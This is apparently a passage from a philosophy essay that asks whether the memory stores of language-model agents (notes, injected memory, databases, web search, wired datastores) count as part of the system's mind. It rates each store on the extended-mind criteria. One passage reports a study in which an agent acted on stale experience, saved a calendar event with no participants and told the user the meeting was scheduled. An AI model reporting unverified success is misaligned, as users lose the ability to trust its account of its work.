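The differences seem to depend on how a fact got in as well as where it is. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model facts in context, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and inferences from them, and added these to the training material. Models trained on the enlarged material did about as well as those with the facts in context, and in many cases better. Dai and colleagues copied a model's internal representation of the subject of a question from one layer of the network to another as it worked out the answer. At the best choice of layers,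 the share of correct two-step answers rose by a factor of between 2.2 and 6.2, for example from 12% to 50% for one model with 7 billion parameters. The copying added no information, because the fact was already in the network, but in a place where the later steps of reasoning couldn't use it. Internal storage can therefore have access problems much like those of a file search that misses an entry.

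### Old and new values in one window

Tests of language models include a close counterpart to Rupert's couples. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models lists in which each of 46 categories, such as visual art, received one value and then replacements, all shuffled together. They asked for either the first value in a category or the latest one. With two replacements per category, the models were right about 94% of the time on both questions. With 299, they got the first value right 25% of the time and the latest value right 3%.

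Every model did better on questions about first values than on questions about latest values, over the whole range. People usually show the opposite pattern in such experiments, because new material disrupts old material more than old material disrupts new. When the models got the latest value wrong, they usually gave an earlier value from the same category and almost never invented one. The models date from 2025 or before, and one of the newest, Claude Opus 4.5, did nearly as well on latest values as on first ones, so the pattern may be weaker in current systems.

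Rupert argues that a notebook shows no interference because a person can read the newer list. A language model that reads its notes does show interference if the notes contain many old values. The file is as inert as Otto's notebook, and the interference arises when the network processes its contents. A developer can avoid it by having the software return only the latest entry. Rupert would probably say this supports his point, since interference is again optional for the store. But interference is a general feature of how these models handle text, and it affects the user's words and the model's own earlier replies as much as anything from a file.

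*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models do show some regularities of human memory. One is the fan effect, in which the more facts someone learns about a subject, the harder each one is to recognize. Another is a well-known false memory effect, in which someone who has studied a list of related words "remembers" another related word that was not on it.

Weights suffer from interference too. Chattaraj and Raj distinguish their results from catastrophic forgetting, in which further training erodes what a model learned earlier, so that new information displaces old, as it usually does in people. None of these studies put the same lists through both kinds of storage, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that weights and context differ even in whether new information displaces old or the reverse. A defender of embedded cognition can fairly call them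 two kinds of memory.

It is less clear that this excludes either of them from cognition. Clark suspects that inner processes differ as much from one another as they do from outer ones. Human working memory holds a few items and long-term memory holds vastly more, yet psychologists count both as cognitive. The weights and the context window differ in a broadly similar way.

Clark also hoped that scientists might find a single framework for inner and outer storage. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) is a step in that direction for AI. It gives one exact law for how much a model can expect to gain from data held in context or from the same data trained into its weights. The law measures performance by code length, the number of bits a model needs to encode the right answer, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives that answer. If the right answer is "53rd Street" and a note raises its probability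 from 1/8 to 1/2, the code length falls from 3 bits to 1, a gain of 2 bits. Adams and Aizawa's objection to Clark would apply here too. They point out that physics also describes brains and notebooks in one framework, so Clark needs a framework that is specifically cognitive. Code length doesn't meet that requirement, because it applies to weather forecasts as well as to memories.

The remaining objection is Rupert's argument from economy, which favors the smallest change to accepted views. It is strong for people, because everyone starts with the same idea of where a person ends, and accepting the extended view means giving that idea up. The argument is weaker for AI systems, because they have no settled boundary. Engineers already draw the boundary of an agent around the model and its harness, and philosophers disagree about whether the thing one talks to is a model, an instance or a thread.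 The argument still has some force, because every experiment in the previous pages can be understood as a network reading text from a file, without assuming that the file is part of the network's mind.

### Denying that standing beliefs are mental

Brie Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, accepts more of Clark and Chalmers's argument than the other critics do. She agrees that Otto's notebook plays the same part in his life as the standing beliefs stored in his brain, and that the notebook is part of his mind if those beliefs are. But she denies that standing beliefs are part of the mind. She argues that only occurrent states, such as the thoughts and sensations a person is having now, belong to the mind in the sense that matters for what a self is. On this view, neither Otto's notebook nor Inga's unrecalled memory of the address is part of a mind.

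One of her reasons is that Otto's notebook affects where he walks only by affecting what he thinks when he reads it. If the notebook wrongly said "51st" and he misread it as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street, just as he would if it said "53rd". Once we know what he is thinking at the time, the notebook adds nothing to the explanation of where he walks. The same holds for retrieval through the prompt. Two agents with the same text in their context windows will behave alike, apart from chance, whatever else is in their files.

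Some stores affect a model's behavior without passing through any state of the network. In the nearest-neighbor model that Khandelwal and colleagues built, the store changes the probability of the next word after the network has finished its computation. Gertler raised a similar problem. She imagines a robot, loaded with Otto's stored information, that bumps his knee and makes his leg shoot out, and she thinks it would be strange to call the kick Otto's own behavior. A similar and difficult question is whether a word counts as the model's own choice when a store has made it the most probable.

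She also describes Ingo, Otto's twin, who shares the notebook and trusts every entry in it, whichever brother wrote it. If the notebook holds Otto's beliefs, the brothers share the very same beliefs, and Ingo can find out what Otto believes just as Otto can. This conflicts with the common idea that each of us has special access to our own mind. Ingo's situation is ordinary for AI systems, because developers can give many agents one store. But the appeal to special access fails for these systems because even a network's occurrent states aren't private. Researchers can inspect its passing internal states, as Sutradhar and Roger did when they found words such as "false" in them. If special access marks the boundary of a mind, it is hard to say where a language model's boundary would be.

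In another of her cases, a demon plants thoughts directly in a woman named Elsa, who once agreed to this. Gertler argues that the demon meets the conditions on the 1998 list, or close variants of them, and that Elsa would still be right to think of it as something outside her. Injected memory is similar in that software decides what the model sees, and the model can't decline to read it. The analogy is imperfect because the model can still doubt injected text, whereas Elsa finds herself believing what the demon plants.

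Clark and Chalmers anticipated a view like Gertler's and objected that it reduces the self to a bundle of passing states with nothing to hold them together. Gertler replies that the products of one car factory form a natural group even though the factory isn't a car. A person's thoughts could likewise belong together because one brain produced them, even if the information stored in that brain isn't among the thoughts. The analogy fits a language model quite well, with the weights and the harness as the factory. Some philosophers, such as Birch, doubt that a conversation with a model contains any lasting subject, so for them the objection has little force against applying Gertler's view to models.

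On her view, a fact that the model could recall from its weights but isn't using is no more part of a mind than a line in MEMORY.md. Her argument therefore doesn't support counting trained-in knowledge as part of the system's mind while excluding agent notes.

### If the claim is only about computation

These objections respond to different claims, and some don't apply to weaker claims. The table compares the objections with the three claims about a store, which differ in strength.

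| Objection | The store holds standing beliefs | Using the store is part of a cognitive process | One computation runs across network and store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection isn't parthood | Applies | Applies | Applies, though computer science offers an answer |
| Text has only borrowed content | Applies | Weaker, because the network's own states take part | Doesn't apply |
| Inner and outer memory behave differently | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
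| Embedded cognition is cheaper | Applies | Applies | Little left to dispute |
| Only occurrent states are mental | Applies, and to the weights as well | Mostly doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

Adams and Aizawa more or less concede the last column. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins had described the crew and instruments of a navy ship as one system that computes the ship's position. Adams and Aizawa replied that he was studying naturally occurring computation, and that only the parts inside people's heads were cognitive. They did not dispute that a computation can include charts and dials. Gertler sets aside the question of outside processing and argues only about particular beliefs and desires.

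The weaker claim is therefore much easier to defend, but opponents of the extended mind can accept it without changing their position. Otto's notebook was interesting because Clark and Chalmers said it held one of his beliefs.

The objection that close connection doesn't make something a part still has some force, because a computation also needs a boundary. A power supply is closely connected to a computer but isn't part of the calculation. The theory of computation has a more settled answer about this boundary than the philosophy of mind does. It describes a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and it counts the tape's contents as part of the computation's state. To measure how much memory a program needs, theorists often give the machine a read-only tape for the input and a second tape it can also write on. Only the second counts as memory. By that convention, an agent's notes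 file is part of its memory, while a hospital's read-only drug handbook is part of the agent's input.

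## Rating five common setups

Under the computer science convention, a store counts as part of a system's memory no matter how well the system uses it. An agent could save notes to a file every day and never read them, and the file would still count.

Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, offers a finer measure that rates how closely a person and an object work together on eight dimensions. One is information flow, which ranges from one-way to reciprocal, and revised notes rank above Otto's notebook on it. The others are reliability, durability, trust, procedural transparency, informational transparency, individualization and transformation. Each dimension describes the relation between a user and an object, so the same object can score differently with different users.

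### What to look for in an AI system

Reliability is whether users can get the information when they need it. A paper diary fails when its owner leaves it at home. An electronic diary also fails when the battery is flat, but if it is stored online, it survives the loss of the phone. Heersmink imagines a fifty-kilogram compass that points north accurately but is too heavy to help a hiker. An AI system has nothing to carry, so a tester would look at outages, access permissions, limits on how much text the software loads, and whether users can switch the store off.

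Durability is how long the relation lasts. People use a shopping list once, a compass from time to time, and a notebook like Otto's for years. Heersmink also separates the length of each use from the number of uses, since someone may use a calculator for ten seconds at a time throughout their life. For an agent, the useful measure is the number of sessions in which it returns to the same store. *Memorix* describes coding agents that often reread files they left in earlier sessions.

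Trust is the user's attitude to whether the information is true. It is broader than Clark's criterion of automatic endorsement because it includes trust that people reach by checking. People trust what they once accepted and wrote down, what a reputable author wrote, and what many others rely on, so past endorsement becomes one reason for trust instead of a separate condition. Trust also depends on nobody else having changed the information. Heersmink mentions an Australian television commercial in which a child uses the computer at home to add items to a parent's shopping list while the parent is shopping. A tester would measure the agent's adoption rate and find out who else can write to the store.

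Procedural transparency is how easily someone can use an object without thinking about how. Otto opens his notebook automatically, whereas a beginner with an abacus has to think about every bead. In an agent, low transparency shows up as failed tool calls and long stretches of reasoning about whether and how to search.

Informational transparency is how easily the user understands what the object contains. Most people can read a weathervane, but few can read the pattern of bands that a biologist uses to compare proteins. Plain text is easy for a language model to read, but a note such as "use fix B, not A" may mean nothing to the agent a month later. A tester could give the agent an old entry and check whether the agent can act on it correctly.

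Individualization is how closely an object has been fitted to its user. Heersmink borrows an example from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who has underlined and annotated some of the books in his professional library. Those books suit Sterelny better than they would suit anyone else, but he hasn't rearranged his working habits around them. If he had, they would be entrenched, meaning that user and object had each adapted to the other. Heersmink counts Otto's notebook as entrenched. For an agent, a tester would ask whether the store reflects the agent's own priorities. The game-playing agents in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* rated the importance of each memory as they wrote it. Their ratings averaged 6.1 for all entries and 7.5 for those they later looked up deliberately.

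Transformation is how much using the object changes the user, the object or both. A visitor who walks around a city with a map for long enough stops needing it. This kind of change in the user is easy to test for in a person, by taking the map away, but hard to find in a language model.

### Where the dimensions fit a model badly

Transformation is the hardest condition to apply because, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, only further training can change a model's long-term knowledge. An agent can look up the museum's address a thousand times and still need the note. Because the model usually can't change, an agent's notes can't become entrenched in the full sense unless developers also train the model to use them. The closest thing to transformation without training lasts only as long as the conversation. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which six models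 disregarded their trained answers in over 60% of cases when some text, even irrelevant text, came before the question.

Heersmink defines procedural transparency by a lack of conscious attention, and nobody can currently show that a model has conscious attention at all. The number of tool calls and the length of the reasoning are substitute measures, but they track effort rather than awareness.

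Two other dimensions are hard to apply only in certain cases. Durability requires a user who persists, so if the user is a single conversation, its relationship with any store is a one-off. Informational transparency makes sense for text, but a store wired into the network holds vectors that the network uses without reading them. People find those vectors opaque, but the dimension concerns how well the user understands the information. Here the user is the network, and the word "understand" hardly applies to it.

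### Why there is no pass mark

Heersmink thinks that some systems are more extended than others. A system that scores high on every dimension is a clear case of extended cognition, and one that scores low on every dimension is merely embedded. He sees no natural border in the large gray area between them, so he doesn't use the dimensions to sort systems into two groups. Clark and Chalmers said something similar about belief, although Heersmink reads their conditions as a stricter test than they probably intended.

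Heersmink also declines to rank the dimensions. When the philosopher Robert Clowes suggested that trust and transparency matter most for external memory, Heersmink replied that favoring those two would lead people to overlook the others. He later relaxed this a little when he and Sutton, in their paper on the Web, singled out information flow, trust, informational transparency and accessibility, but they allowed that other purposes might call for a different choice.

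The dimensions aren't independent, so adding up their scores can be misleading. Heersmink says people tend to individualize objects they use often, and individualized objects are usually trusted and easy to use. A store can therefore score well on four dimensions just because its user wrote it.

### The ratings

In the table, "the system" means the model plus its harness, without the store. The company database holds documents that employees wrote, and software searches it on every turn. The wired datastore is like the one in the nearest-neighbor model that Khandelwal and colleagues built. The first four rows are the features from Clark and Chalmers's 1998 paper, and the other eight are Heersmink's dimensions. All the ratings are judgments rather than measurements.

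| | Company database | Web search the model calls | Injected user memory | Agent's own revised notes | Wired datastore | Otto's notebook | Clark's home-library book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy | High | Medium | High | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Direct availability | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Automatic endorsement | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
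| Past endorsement | Low | Low | Medium | High | Low | High | Low |
| Information flow | One-way | One-way | Two-way | Reciprocal | One-way | Two-way | One-way |
| Reliability | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | High | Low |
| Durability | High | Low | High | High | High | High | Low |
| Trust | High | Medium | High | High | Unclear | High | High |
| Procedural transparency | High | Medium | High | Medium | High | High | Medium |
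| Informational transparency | High | Medium | High | High | Unclear | High | High |
| Individualization | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Transformation | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings for Otto's notebook mostly follow Heersmink, who places it high in his scheme and a tourist's city map somewhere in the middle. The ratings for the library book that Clark excluded assume an ordinary book that its owner seldom opens.

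Web search is the easiest setup to rate wrongly. Heersmink and Sutton rated three websites for a typical college student. Wikipedia scored low to medium, the film database IMDB medium, and Google Search medium to high. The Google score seems to contradict Clark, who excluded Google, but Heersmink and Sutton were rating the search engine itself, which students use every day and whose ranking of pages they rarely question. The table rates the pages that a search returns, because those contain the facts an agent acts on. An agent may use the search tool constantly but see a particular page only once.

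The notes get only a medium rating for constancy because models differ widely in how often they open files that the harness hasn't loaded. They also get a medium for individualization because other models can use an agent's notes about as well as the agent can. Their high rating for automatic endorsement rests on newer evidence. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, gave six models tasks involving small services, such as a calendar, that changed between tasks without announcement. In one case, the name of the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The tool description in the agent's context listed the new name, but the agent repeated its earlier call. The calendar accepted the call and stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

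Agents with earlier experience searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks and agents with out-of-date experience in only 23%. The failure also appeared when the experience came from memory files, retrieved notes or saved skills. Otto would make a similar mistake if he walked to the museum's old address, past a sign giving the new one. These agents met the condition of automatic endorsement, which requires only that an agent act on an entry without examining it. They may not have been firmly convinced of anything, since models readily drop their own answers when someone contradicts them.

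### An invented log

Ratings like these would be more useful if developers could replace some of them with counts. In an invented example with invented numbers, an agent books travel for a company and has two stores, its own notes and a collection of outside documents such as hotel brochures and transit guides. For each store, the agent's developers examine 200 occasions on which the store held one relevant entry.

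| Invented log | Own notes | Outside documents |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions with a relevant entry | 200 | 200 |
| Agent consulted the store | 180 | 120 |
| Agent found the right entry | 162 | 108 |
| Agent acted on it without checking | 154 | 65 |
| Overall | 77% | 32.5% |

Each step corresponds to one of the notebook conditions. The system consulted its notes in 180 of 200 cases (90%), the search found the right entry in 162 of those 180 (90%), and the system adopted the entry in 154 of those 162 (about 95%). Multiplying the three rates gives 77%. For the outside documents, the rates are 60%, 90% and about 60%, which multiply to 32.5%.

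The agent found the right entry equally often in both stores, so access explains none of the gap. The overall figure for the outside documents would have been about 49% if the agent had consulted them as often as its notes, and about 51% if it had instead accepted them as readily as its notes. Low consultation and low acceptance therefore lowered the figure by about the same amount.

The overall figure is convenient for comparing stores, but developers should also report the rate for each of the three steps. An agent that always opened its notes, always found the entry and accepted 77% of what it found would also score 77%, but it would be a more cautious reader than Otto. If the occasions were independent, 200 of them would give each overall figure a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, which is much smaller than the gap between the two stores.

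Real agents may do worse at the last step. In the harder tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents retrieved text containing the correct value in 55 episodes and acted on it in 30 of them (55%). At that rate, with the first two steps unchanged, the notes in the invented log would score 44% instead of 77%.

Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, found still lower use. They traced what coding agents did with each entry they received, in 8,000 runs with three memory systems. Depending on the system, the agents left between 51% and 80% of the relevant entries unused. Their success rate stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the rate with no memory. This may be partly because, in two of the systems, most entries repeated something the agent could still see in its context window.

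These low figures are hard to reconcile with agents that copy their past calls without checking them. The source of the entries may explain some of the difference. One of the three memory systems supplied lessons condensed from other people's discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, whereas the agents in *Experience Rot* followed records of their own actions. The kind of information may also matter, since an agent can copy a whole call that worked last time but has to work out how to apply a general lesson. No experiment has compared the two kinds of entry directly.

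A log also can't show whether the store made a difference. To find out, the developers could change the entry and rerun some of the 154 occasions, which would be a version of the shuffled-table test in *The Library Theorem*. To check past endorsement, they would need a separate record of how each entry got into the store.

### How the order changes

A crude score helps show how much each choice matters. If a high rating counts as 2, a medium as 1 and a low as 0, the maximum score for the four 1998 features is 8. Otto's notebook scores 8, and the library book scores 1.

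| | All four features (out of 8) | Without past endorsement (out of 6) | All four, bare model as the system (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own revised notes | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Injected user memory | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Wired datastore | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Company database | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Web search the model calls | 2 | 2 | 2 |

These ratings count every feature equally, and a different weighting would reorder the middle rows. Web search would stay at the bottom because it scores lowest, or ties for lowest, in every column.

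Without the past endorsement condition, the company database rates as high as the agent's notes, because it no longer matters that the agent wrote the notes itself. The philosopher David Ludwig argues that this is the right result in a case that Heersmink and Sutton describe. Laura updates one fact in a Wikipedia entry, leaves another unchanged, and later forgets which one she updated. The process of looking up either fact is the same, so Ludwig sees no reason to say that she already believed one and not the other. An agent that edits one line of a company document and then starts a new conversation is in the same position as Laura.

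Ludwig accepts that dropping the condition leads to an explosion of beliefs, since Wikipedia then meets all the others. Heersmink and Sutton reply that the wider set of dimensions can exclude Wikipedia, mainly because information flows one way and nobody tailors it to a particular reader. This works less well for a company database, which shares those two weaknesses but is used every day by the same system, which has good reason to trust it. The database therefore falls somewhere in the middle on the wider set.

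The ratings change more if the system is only the bare model in a single conversation, without its harness. The company database and the injected memory both lose their high rating for constancy, because the harness does all the lookups. The notes' rating for past endorsement falls to low because they come from an earlier conversation, and the injected memory's rating falls for the same reason. The wired datastore keeps all its ratings, because the network's own internal state starts each lookup.

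Khan and Lipizzi's division of the conditions explains this pattern. In their view, a store's speed determines whether it is available, while the wiring of the agent's loop determines whether the agent consults it and acts on the result. The harness contains most of that wiring, so excluding it removes much of what made the stores look integrated. Excluding the harness may also understate what the system can do. Van Duijn and colleagues cite the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which a model failed to coordinate until steps for explicit reasoning and checking were added, and then played reasonably.

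### A verdict on each setup

These verdicts assume that the notebook conditions are a fair test. Adams and Aizawa don't think they are, and would call all five stores tools, partly because they hold that written text gets its meaning only from people.

Open web search is a tool, not part of the system's memory. This is the firmest of the five verdicts, because web pages do badly on several conditions whichever system is considered. A model that decides to search and reads the results meets Chalmers's later requirement that the thinker act and perceive, but that requirement concerns how extension works, and meeting it isn't enough to make web pages part of the system's memory.

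A company database that software searches on every turn is a heavily used reference work, not part of the system's cognition. This verdict is moderately firm if past endorsement is a required condition, and weak otherwise. Under Clark's three criteria alone, the system would count as believing pages it had never retrieved, as with the hospital's drug handbook, which seems a good reason to keep some condition about origin.

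The datastore wired into the network is fairly clearly part of the system that does the computing. It is much less clear that the text in it expresses what the system believes. The store scores 5 in all three columns, which is close to the maximum when past endorsement doesn't count but middling when it does. The trust ratings are also doubtful, because a developer's setting determines how much each entry counts. If the store is memory at all, it is more like Inga's biological memory than Otto's notebook.

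Injected user memory is the borderline case. It leans towards being part of an assistant's memory of a particular person, because the facts are present from the start of each chat and the assistant uses them readily. This verdict is weak, partly because the companies that run these assistants publish too little to calculate a consultation rate. It also covers only the assistant's beliefs about the user, not the user's own beliefs. Xiang and colleagues add that an assistant has to keep track of whom a memory applies to, since a user's tolerance for risk, for example, shouldn't shape advice for a group of other people.

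Of the five setups, an agent's own revised notes are the best candidate for being part of its cognition. If the system is the model plus its harness, reading and revising the notes is plausibly part of the system's remembering, much as consulting his notebook is part of Otto's. The case is moderately strong for agents that check their notes before acting, and weak for the many combinations of model and harness in which the agent often doesn't look. The stronger claim, that the notes hold the agent's beliefs, has to be judged entry by entry. It is most plausible for a fact that the agent was relying on when it wrote the note, can find again, and hasn't garbled in later revisions. If the system is a single conversation, the claim about beliefs is much weaker, because the notes were written in an earlier conversation.
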